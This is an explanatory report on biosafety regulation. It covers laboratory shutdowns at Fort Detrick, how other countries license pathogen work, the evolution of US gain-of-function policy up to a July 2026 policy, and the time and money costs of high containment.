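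NIH may publish the comments after it has reviewed them. The objections already on record come from meetings held before the draft appeared, and some may have shaped it. According to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), some participants at a meeting with the American Society for Microbiology wanted NIH to give biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments. Some also thought that biosafety committees should not review non-medical plant research, while others feared a gap in oversight of research that needs no agriculture department permit. The draft leaves out modified plants, which could create that gap.

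Campus safety staff were more worried about money. NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026) records a meeting with their professional association. Participants warned that small institutions would find a wider scope harder to manage than large ones would, and suggested setting aside a percentage of grant money for biosafety. Some also wanted anonymous incident reporting, so that people could report without fear of punishment.

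These complaints are reasonable, but they come from people the policy would cover. It would not apply to the company without NIH funding. NIH seems aware of this, since it has requested comments on how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it doesn't fund.

### Two shutdowns at Fort Detrick

Two laboratories at Fort Detrick, the Maryland army base where much of modern biosafety began, have had to stop work in recent years, one closed by a regulator and the other by the department that owned it.

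The first was the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases. In May 2018, a flood disabled the steam plant that sterilised its waste water. The institute switched to a chemical system, which required many changes to its building, procedures and working practices (Army Times, *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine*, 2019). CDC inspected the institute in June 2019 and suspended its registration in July. Maryland Matters, a local news site, reported that the reasons included the waste-water system, staff who did not follow local procedures, and a lack of regular recertification training.

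CDC's inspectors also found that a researcher had propped open a door that should have stayed shut while staff moved a large amount of hazardous waste, which may have exposed unprotected people nearby. Inventories were inaccurate, and the ceilings were cracked in rooms that were supposed to be sealed. Leaks had occurred inside the laboratory, but there was no sign that a pathogen had escaped. According to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020), CDC inspected the institute again in November 2019 and allowed its most dangerous work to restart case by case. It lifted the remaining restrictions in March 2020, about eight months after the suspension.

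In this case, CDC used the select agent rules to stop work at a military laboratory that the government considers important, and it did not have to wait for an escape. But the suspension came fourteen months after the May 2018 flood, and the institute had used its modified waste system for a long time by then.

The second was the Integrated Research Facility, a BSL-4 laboratory at NIH's infectious disease institute. In late April 2025, the health department, which includes NIH, stopped all research there. An anonymous official told Fox News that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. The department put the facility's director on leave, and the official said the director had not immediately reported the incident to her superiors. A spokesman said the pause would last until the department could "correct the safety culture at this facility".

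Damaged protective equipment in a BSL-4 laboratory is a good reason to stop work. But the public knows much less about this case than about the Army's, and most of the detail comes from one anonymous official. There may also have been other motives for the shutdown. According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab*, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promised before taking office to try to shut down infectious disease research at NIH.

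It is not clear when the stand-down ended or how much work restarted. In a March 2026 letter, Maryland's representatives asked the department when it had officially lifted the stand-down, when the laboratory would be fully operational, what had become of its 168 staff, and whether any safety procedures had changed (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2026). The same month, Gibson, a local radio reporter, described the laboratory as "largely inactive". The department may have lifted the order without restarting the research. NIH had meanwhile moved the laboratory to another division, and the institute was reportedly giving biodefence a lower priority.

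The Army institute could show a regulator that it had retrained its staff and repaired its waste system. It is less clear how a laboratory would show that it had corrected its safety culture, or who outside the department could check. An owner can act faster than a regulator and on less evidence, which is useful in an emergency, but the owner can also keep a laboratory closed for reasons unrelated to safety.

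A shutdown can also disrupt the work of people who did nothing wrong. In May 2026 the agriculture department ordered Indiana University to close one biologist's laboratory, and the order also locked almost 50 researchers out of neighbouring rooms. Most of them had no connection with the laboratory, according to an email from the department chair quoted in *IU lab lockdown causes severe disruption for other researchers* (Indiana Public Media, 2026). They had to abandon experiments that had been running for months. The agriculture department had found the laboratory in compliance earlier that year and did not say why it was investigating.

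### Countries that regulate every laboratory

Canada also used to have a gap in its rules, because laboratories that imported human pathogens needed a permit but those that obtained them within the country generally did not. Parliament passed the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009, and its licensing system came fully into force in 2015. Anyone who works with a human pathogen in Risk Groups 2 to 4 now needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, unless an exemption applies. This requirement is the same whether a university, a hospital or a company pays for the work.

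Each licence holder must appoint a biological safety officer, meet the national containment standard and report exposures to the agency, which can inspect the lab. People who handle the agents of greatest security concern also need a security clearance. Breaches can lead to fines or prison. In Canada, the company with the tuberculosis bacterium would need a licence, and the authorities would know where it was.

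Britain reaches a similar result through workplace safety law, mostly by requiring notifications instead of licences. An employer must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, before first using microbes from the British equivalents of Risk Groups 2 to 4. Riskier genetic work needs the regulator's consent, and work with certain animal pathogens needs a licence. The regulations list containment measures for each level, so much of what is advice in the BMBL is a legal duty in Britain. Courts can impose unlimited fines and prison sentences of up to two years.

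Britain also changed who regulates laboratories. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright, in Surrey, that housed a government-funded institute and a vaccine company. The government department that licensed and inspected the site for animal pathogens was also a major customer of the institute. An official review led by Bill Callaghan recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, and the government did so. The Pirbright laboratories already had licences when the virus escaped, so licensing every laboratory does not guarantee containment.

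China's rules give officials more control over individual experiments. The State Council issued them in 2004, after the first SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. They sort microbes into four categories, with the most dangerous in category 1, the reverse of WHO's order. BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories have to register with local authorities and may not experiment with highly pathogenic microbes. BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories need national accreditation and also need government approval for experiments with those microbes. A national Biosecurity Law followed in 2021. On paper the Chinese system is stricter than the American one, but outsiders have few ways to find out how consistently officials enforce it.

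The three countries show that a government can regulate laboratories regardless of who funds them, but not that doing so makes accidents rarer. A country that requires every laboratory to report accidents will record more of them than one that doesn't, even if its laboratories are safer.

### A single US biosafety agency

Some Americans want one agency to oversee all dangerous biological research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that an independent agency that neither performs nor funds research should oversee the most dangerous experiments on pathogens. His model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in 1974 because the previous agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), the campaign group Biosafety Now asked for rules that apply to everyone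 and for Congress to write them into law. NIH can do neither by itself, because it has no power over a company that doesn't want its funding.

The argument is also about independence, because NIH writes biosafety rules for research that it funds and runs laboratories of its own. In 2017 the GAO raised a similar concern about the select agent programme, finding that it was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversees. CDC and the agriculture department run the programme and also have laboratories registered with it. The two agencies had already reduced the problem by inspecting each other's laboratories.

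One objection to a central agency is that it would know too little about the work. The microbiologists who wanted stronger biosafety officers made a related point, and an officer who has walked through the laboratory probably understands its risks better than an official in Washington. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, objects to a single set of rules because biology changes faster than regulatory categories. He prefers a common framework under which similar risks receive similar oversight wherever they occur.

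Rules written into law are also harder to relax, whereas NIH could loosen its 1976 Guidelines without Congress's agreement. A new agency would also cost money, and compliance would be hardest for small companies and colleges. The agency would still be open to political pressure. If a single agency could close any laboratory in the country, a mistaken or politically motivated order could do much more damage than the one in Indiana.

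Most of these objections apply to an agency that makes detailed decisions about experiments. They are much weaker against a basic licence like Canada's, under which the government knows who holds dangerous microbes and can inspect the holders, while a local safety officer handles most of the detail. Congress could give that job to a new agency or extend the select agent programme to more microbes. Extending the programme would be quicker, because the inspectors and legal powers already exist, but it would leave the programme under two departments that run laboratories themselves.

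## How experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous are reviewed

Even a longer list of regulated microbes would miss some dangers, because scientists can make a microbe more dangerous than any on the list. Most biosafety rules also cover only how to carry out an experiment safely, but since 2011, US officials have had to decide whether some experiments should happen at all.

Review of these experiments began to change because of work on H5N1 bird flu. The virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them caught it from birds, and it does not spread easily between people. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could acquire this ability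 in nature, and which genetic changes health officials should watch for. Both groups had NIH money and worked in high-containment laboratories, but no US rule had required anyone to consider whether the viruses should be made.

Publication was also a worry, because once a journal has published how to make a virus, someone else can repeat the work in a less safe laboratory or use it to cause harm. A US government advisory board first recommended that the two groups leave out these details. It reversed that recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published both papers in full that year.

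### The US rules from 2011 to 2025

The bird flu researchers voluntarily stopped their experiments until January 2013 to give governments and other scientists time to respond, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In March 2012, the US government told its agencies to review research that made certain agents more lethal, more transmissible or otherwise more harmful. Officials could require a plan to reduce the risk. If that wasn't enough, they could classify the research or end its funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012).

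These reviews covered only 15 agents and toxins, which did not include the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, reported that scientists who wanted to work with the 15 also faced new conditions for funding, which pleased many people but not some advocates of tougher oversight. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, a further policy announced in September 2014 required federally funded scientists to tell their institutions when work with the 15 might be open to misuse.

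In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had allowed ten of them to resume.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such proposals. Its agencies, mainly NIH, had to send the department any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A departmental committee then weighed the risks and benefits. Klotz and Koblentz, two scientists who advise an arms control group, thought the principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

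The committee is known to have reviewed only three projects in roughly its first five years, although NIH funds tens of thousands. The number may be low because very few scientists wanted to do this kind of work, or because the NIH staff who decided which proposals the committee saw read the rule narrowly. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not given the staff a clear standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

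The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. It replaced the short list with wide categories of pathogens, including some that threaten crops and livestock, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). It was still narrower than a proposal from the previous year (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had criticised the earlier rules for years, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the government planned to tell the public about risky projects.

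The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, so nobody can say how many projects the policy would have covered. The order set a 120-day deadline for a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was in place. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) described how the agency would end or suspend such work. According to news reports that summer, about 40 projects were suspended, including studies of the tuberculosis bacterium. The replacement policy came more than ten months after the deadline.

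### What the July 2026 policy covers

The United States Government (2026) dated the new policy July 20 and released it on July 28. Federal agencies may no longer pay for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home or abroad. To fall under the ban, a project must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. The agent does more harm. This includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise.
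2. The agent disrupts a helpful immune response or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. The agent resists a useful drug or other treatment, or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. The agent infects different species or different tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to the agent.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

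The project must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and dangerous information can also count.

The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the outcomes to the Fink Report, a 2004 study by a committee of the US National Academies. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH's working definition in 2025 began with research that made an agent more transmissible or better able to cause disease. The executive order already listed the seven outcomes, but it covered research that sought or achieved them. The words "substantial risk" extend coverage to scientists who neither want nor expect such an outcome.

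The larger change is from a list of pathogens to a test of risk. Like other fixed rules, a list is easy to check, but it doesn't cover a microbe that nobody thought to include. The SARS virus caused an international outbreak in 2003 but was still missing from the 2012 list. The new test can apply to any microbe or toxin capable of harming people, animals or plants, spoiling food, or damaging equipment. According to Mondaq, institutions that receive federal money must now check all their life sciences research against the definitions, including work that nobody considers dangerous.

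Such a broad test depends heavily on how people interpret it. For example, a biologist might take a bacterium that causes only mild skin infections and make it resistant to an antibiotic that doctors use. That resistance is one of the outcomes listed in the policy, but whether the policy covers her work also depends on the requirement of serious consequences for society, and the policy sets no threshold for how serious they must be.

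The policy also has a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a special review. A project belongs in this category if experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". The category excludes experiments where the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. This wording comes almost unchanged from the 2024 policy. The government did not define "substantial risk", so it is unclear when a non-trivial likelihood becomes high enough for a ban.

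Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could approve an experiment that made a virus more dangerous if they thought the benefits justified it and the laboratory was safe enough. Now better containment can't make a prohibited experiment eligible for federal money. The plan that accompanies a reviewed project must show how the researchers will change the experiment to avoid dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than how they will do that research safely. A footnote advises readers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments, but it does not explain how a benefit could justify funding a project that meets the definition.

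The policy allows purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A researcher may therefore use software to design a new biological agent, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

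### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a university virologist wants NIH money to find out whether a virus that infects farm animals could become resistant to the main drug against it. If resistance is likely, vets need another drug in reserve. There are no known cases of the virus infecting people.

Before she applies, she must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. Resistance to a useful drug is on the list, so she has to estimate how likely the experiment is to produce a resistant virus and how much damage such a virus could do if it got out. She may honestly conclude that resistance is possible but very unlikely, or that farmers could control an outbreak without the drug, and in either case she attests that the project meets neither definition.

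A designated official at the university, the institutional contact, certifies that her application is accurate. The university attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that she answered correctly. NIH then reviews the attestation and is supposed to identify any risky project that she and the university missed. But nobody has to assess the project's risks and benefits, and the federal review body does not have to consider it. The people who check her answer rely on her description of the experiment, as a biosafety committee does, so her own judgement largely determines whether anyone else looks closely.

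If she decides instead that the project may be covered, she and her university's institutional review entity must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before she applies. The entity is a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise, none of whom may have conflicts of interest. The policy encourages but doesn't require the university to include local residents and members of its biosafety committee. The researcher helps write the analysis of her own project, which creates incentives that are part of a wider problem with self-review.

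If NIH is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan might change the experiment, restrict access to the laboratory and its materials, tighten computer security, or set conditions on what she can publish. NIH sends both documents to an independent review body, a single federal panel for all the funding agencies. Its members will include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security.

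The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the material, "to the extent practicable". In a declared public health or farming emergency, or for work critical to national security, the head of a funding agency may request an expedited review if the potential benefits exceed the risks. That review should take no more than 30 days. NIH makes the final decision about funding.

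If the panel recommends the project and NIH funds it, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If an unexpected result suggests that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and tell the institutional contact, the committee and NIH within 24 hours. This duty applies to every federally funded life scientist, including those who signed negative attestations.

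The scientist also has to notice the problem. If she studies drug resistance, she may never test whether the resistant virus spreads more easily, and then she has no result to report. Under the policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report such research can lose her current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties could fall on someone who made an honest mistake. The threat may make careful scientists more watchful, but it also gives them a reason not to investigate a puzzling result too closely.

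The panel may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but it could check far fewer. Even if it always checked a quarter, an investigator who wrongly signed four attestations would have about a one in three chance of having none of them audited. Auditors would also rely mainly on the investigator's own documents unless they visited her laboratory or interviewed her staff.

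The legal risk may do more than the audit to discourage lying. Every grant must now state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which is part of what the government has to prove under the False Claims Act. Under that law, people who knowingly make false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private citizen, such as a technician in the laboratory, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The law is much less useful against a scientist who sincerely believed her experiment was safe.

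### Who had to know about the Boston University virus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus they had made to learn why the Omicron variant caused milder disease. The hybrid combined Omicron's spike protein with the rest of an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. In mice bred to be highly susceptible, the early strain killed every animal, the hybrid killed 80% and Omicron killed none. The researchers worked at BSL-3, and the university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had both approved the experiment.

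NIH's infectious disease institute, which had given the team grants, had not reviewed the experiment. One of its officials told reporters that neither the grant applications nor the progress reports had made clear that the team might be enhancing a pathogen with pandemic potential. The university replied that it had no duty to tell the institute, because it had funded the experiment with its own money and the federal grants had only supported tools and techniques the team used.

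The two sides also disagreed about whether the virus was more dangerous. The university pointed out that the hybrid had killed fewer mice than the early strain. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron, the variant spreading among people at the time, which had killed none of the mice. Both comparisons were accurate, but neither showed how the hybrid would behave in people, since these mice die from coronavirus infections that most people survive.

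Boston University's argument that it had used its own money would matter less under the July 2026 policy. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous and potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that they pay for in other ways, and report it each year to their main federal funder. But an annual report might reach NIH months after the experiment had ended, and the policy does not ban such work when no federal money is involved. Institutions without federal funding don't have to report anything, though the government strongly encourages them to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could affect their eligibility for funding later.

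The other argument could happen again in the same form. The policy covers research that "enhances" an agent's harmful consequences, but does not say which strain the new agent should be compared with. Comparing a new virus with its most dangerous parent would exclude many hybrids from the policy, while comparing it with the mildest would include many that are no more dangerous than viruses already in nature. Investigators can choose the comparison that suits them unless the agencies' guidance specifies one.

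### The arguments for and against the policy

Supporters emphasize how much harm an escape could do. A virus that can spread between people might kill far beyond the city where it escaped, and its victims would have had no say in the experiment. Estimates of the risk vary enormously, but even a small chance of the worst outcomes could outweigh the value of a useful paper. Lipsitch has long argued for more oversight for this reason, and cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Wain-Hobson welcomes the new policy, including its ban on mirror organisms. He also approves of its case-by-case treatment of grey areas, because no list can anticipate everything scientists might try.

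They also expect the policy to be easier to enforce. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) describes it as one clear standard in place of several complex and subjective ones. The written attestations give some support to the expectation of easier enforcement. Under the older rules, a scientist could fail to mention a risk without saying that there was none. Now she has to sign a statement, which an investigator can later compare with her laboratory notebooks. The claim that the standard is clear is much harder to defend, because its central terms are so open to interpretation.

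ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argues that the policy's categories are so broad that shutting down the research in them would make the country less able to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely. But he saw the policy as a step towards making other countries meet American standards. Infectious disease and biosafety specialists raised similar worries about preparedness in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

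The policy says it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, but that may not help a scientist whose work comes several steps before a product. For example, to find out whether a vaccine will keep working, researchers may need to know how a virus could evade it, and evading a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes. The suspension of tuberculosis studies in 2025 suggests that this worry is realistic. Drug resistance is one of the main obstacles to treating tuberculosis, and probably few of the people who called for an end to experiments that might start a pandemic had tuberculosis research in mind.

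People also disagree about how much knowledge would be lost under a ban. Defenders of the bird flu experiments say that health officials can now check viruses from birds and other animals for the mutations found in those experiments. Critics reply that a mutation may have a different effect in another strain, and that scientists can often learn as much from a disabled virus. Both sides can point to examples, so a reviewer would have to judge each proposed experiment individually.

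Vague wording may also lead investigators who fear a five-year penalty to drop safe projects or never propose them. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy was meant "to put a chill" on infectious disease research of all kinds. Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, was also uneasy, telling Reardon that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

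Some supporters of tighter rules would also take the final decision away from the agencies that fund research. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* backs a bill from senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters that would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. The new federal panel is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and it only makes recommendations. But it will have to name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which the 2017 committee did not do.

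### What had happened by late November 2026

The funding agencies had until October 18, 2026, 90 days after the policy's date, to set up the panel. By late November, there was no public sign that they had done so.

The policy's 120-day deadline for guidance to research institutions was November 17. But its introduction gives departments and agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue guidance suited to their own missions. The two passages may refer to different documents, or the drafters may have failed to reconcile them. In its July notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH took the earlier date as its deadline. In late November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy under future changes in *Immediate*, its running list of policy changes for staff, and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list included an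 NIH notice from November 16, so Harvard was keeping it up to date.

The delay matters most to scientists whose projects NIH has already flagged. Their work stays suspended until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists, and some of them have been waiting since the summer of 2025. The policy stopped research before there was a federal panel to review projects and let the safe ones continue.

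Universities must set up review entities, appoint institutional contacts and introduce annual training by January 16, 2027. It is still unclear which institutions need a review entity. One passage in the policy requires one at every institution that receives federal life sciences funding, while others mention only institutions whose research could involve dangerous gain-of-function work. Under the broader requirement, a small college that studies plants or yeast might have to recruit a committee of five qualified people without conflicts of interest, even if it never had a proposal to review.

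## What stricter containment costs in time and money

The money spent on strict containment goes mostly to buildings and staff, and the procedures take up time at almost every stage of an experiment. Some of these burdens are easy to measure, such as the minutes a worker needs to put on a BSL-4 suit, but many are not. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) asked laboratories what burdens the select agent rules had placed on them. They found some figures for spending and paperwork but hardly any for the consequences, such as abandoned projects or scientists who left the field. They spoke to a limited number of people, so their study is better evidence of which burdens exist than of how common they are.

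### Buildings and upkeep

High-containment laboratories take years to design, build and test, according to Tradeline (2020), a publisher that covers the planning of research buildings. Converting part of an existing building can also be expensive, because the new rooms need their own ductwork and drainage, often installed while people are still working next door. A planner at Flad Architects told Tradeline that most of the firm's renovations cover only 2,000 to 5,000 square feet, and that the cost per square foot can be surprisingly high. A colleague said that the controls that keep air flowing into the laboratory are a less visible expense.

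Rents give a rough idea of how much costs differ between biosafety levels. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science charges $1.22 per square foot per month for BSL-2 space and $4.36 for BSL-3, according to VIMS's *Rental Rates*. At those rates, a 500-square-foot laboratory would cost $610 a month at BSL-2 and $2,180 at BSL-3. These are one institute's prices, and an institute may subsidise its rooms. Kansas State University charges its own researchers $162 a day for a 200-square-foot BSL-3 laboratory, according to BRI's *Schedule of Charges*. Over a full month, that is more than five times the Virginia BSL-3 rate per square foot, though it includes routine staff support.

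Laboratories that hold select agents also pay for security. Berger and colleagues found that maintaining the security equipment cost about as much as buying and installing it, although they do not say over how many years. Universities and veterinary diagnostic laboratories could not get federal grants for this upkeep. The average veterinary diagnostic laboratory was about 40 years old, so meeting the rules would often have required major building work.

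Many laboratories decided that staying registered to work with select agents was not worth the time and money. Some let their registrations lapse after the rules changed in 2005, and others gave theirs up after the government tightened security again in 2012. At least one large drug company closed some of its select agent laboratories and hired contract laboratories instead. Contract laboratories pass the cost of security on in their fees, and the government pays most of those fees because it funds most drug and vaccine development for these microbes. Unless the biodefence budget grows, the government can then fund less research.

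### Getting in, working and getting out

Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, several of whom worked in American BSL-4 suit laboratories, describe how long routine procedures take there in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (2012). Going in takes at least 15 minutes and coming out about 20. Changing the suit's outer gloves and testing it for leaks adds 15 to 30 minutes. A worker who goes in once before lunch and once after therefore spends at least 70 minutes a day on entry and exit, about 15% of an eight-hour day. She may also have to wait for a colleague to finish in the decontamination shower.

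Work inside is also slower. The worker breathes through an air hose, which she must disconnect and reconnect as she moves around. She wears at least two pairs of gloves, the outer pair too big for her, which makes it hard to label tubes, and one batch of virus may fill 500 to 1,000 of them. Her face shield keeps her from getting her eyes close to the microscope. The air supply is so loud that colleagues write notes or mime to each other. Taking and processing blood samples from 24 to 30 monkeys takes four to six technicians a whole day.

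Shurtleff and colleagues do not say how long the same tasks take at BSL-2, so their account does not show how much BSL-4 slows research overall. Some of the extra time makes the work safer. They consider slow, careful work the best protection against needle sticks, and some institutions limit the hours a person may spend in a suit because tired people make mistakes.

Laboratory space is also scarce. Tests that a company needs for drug approval often share rooms with basic research, and they get priority. A monkey study can occupy its space for 45 days after infection. Shurtleff and colleagues describe this competition for space but give no waiting times.

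### Training, clearance and approvals

A new BSL-4 worker may wait months before she can enter the laboratory. According to Shurtleff and colleagues, medical and psychological screening takes one to two months or longer, and background investigations take three months to two years, depending on the clearance the institution requires. The basic FBI check for select agents is quicker. Berger and colleagues put it at one to a few months for US citizens and much longer for some foreigners. The worker may then need experience at BSL-3, followed by many supervised hours with a mentor.

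For the most dangerous select agents, background checks and suitability assessments can cost more than $2,000 per person. The salary a laboratory pays while it waits for a new employee's clearance is probably a larger expense. A technician who earns $60,000 a year, for example, is paid $15,000 during a three-month wait. Meanwhile she can practise in a BSL-2 room, but she can do little or no select agent work, because a cleared colleague has to escort her everywhere. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because of these delays. The delays also put grants at risk, because a laboratory that cannot hire in time may miss the milestones it promised its funder.

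Most evidence on how these waits have changed is anecdotal. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Army virologist Lisa Hensley says she got clearance for a BSL-4 laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a BSL-3 laboratory to train. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany that was taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection. Her laboratory followed Army rules on top of the civilian ones, so its delays may have been longer than most.

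Approval systems also take time from people whose work turns out not to need approval. Berger and colleagues advise governments to count every proposal that someone has to check, not only those that fall under a policy. By that measure, the burden of the July 2026 policy includes the time spent checking harmless research.

Security requirements change most sharply when regulators add a microbe to the select agent list. Research on it goes from having no special security requirements to having the full set, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). A long-running project may then have to stop because the university can't secure the room or a scientist fails the background check.

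### Papers per dollar before and after 2002

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure the overall effect of the security laws that Congress passed after the September 11 and anthrax attacks. For the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, they divided the number of research papers by the US research funding awarded. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. This comparison matters because microbiology as a whole might have been getting more expensive. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports the averages used to calculate the last column.

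| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not a select agent) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become roughly two to five times as expensive. But the cost per paper also rose by half for the microbe that the laws did not cover. If the same general trend affected all three microbes, the cost per paper rose by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

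Even these lower figures may overstate the effect of the laws. Morse notes that the study did not account for the kind of research being funded. Animal experiments at BSL-3 and BSL-4 are expensive, and a shift towards them would have reduced the number of papers per dollar under any rules. Laboratory animals had also become more expensive, and universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants. Morse had some stake in defending the rules, because he worked at CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the select agent programme, but his objections are sound.

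The timing is another problem, because funding for both microbes rose after the attacks, and a sudden rise can lower the number of papers per dollar for a while. Newcomers have to learn the work and buy equipment, and their papers appear years after their grants. The team acknowledged that it could not match the money to particular papers, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010). The same laws also coincided with a much larger increase for anthrax than for Ebola. Perhaps Ebola laboratories already had tight security and so had less to add, or perhaps much of the anthrax increase had other causes.

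The field grew under the laws, with more papers, authors and institutions, although more authors also left. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. The fall in anthrax papers was in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the laws restricted that work least.

Morse reports that about 40% of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research funds for security upgrades. But in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators said that these agents should be regulated. In *Catching bugs*, a study of the select agent programme for AI policymakers, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) call the evidence that the programme has hindered biodefence "limited and mixed".

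The laws probably did make research more expensive, but nobody knows by how much, and a factor of five is likely too high. The study also measured the effect of security laws rather than biosafety levels. Anthrax and Ebola laboratories already needed containment before 2001, so a university cannot use the figures to estimate the cost of moving an experiment from BSL-2 to BSL-3.

### Who gains from a safer laboratory

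A simple model shows how these costs compare with the benefit. The chance that a project causes an escape is roughly the chance per hour of work multiplied by the number of hours. Stricter containment lowers the chance per hour, but it also slows the work, so people handle the microbe for longer. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Less strict level | Stricter level |
|---|---|---|
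| Hours of work with the microbe | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Chance of escape per hour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance of escape during the project | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| Average loss to society, if an escape costs $10 billion | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Average loss to the laboratory, if it bears $10 million | $1,000 | $250 |

The stricter level makes each hour of work ten times safer, but the project takes two and a half times as long, so the project as a whole is only four times safer. This saves society $750,000 on average. If the stricter level costs an extra $200,000, society is $550,000 better off, but the laboratory has spent $200,000 to save itself an average of $750. The precaution would pay for itself only if an escape would cost the laboratory about $2.7 billion or more, and very few laboratories could pay that much.

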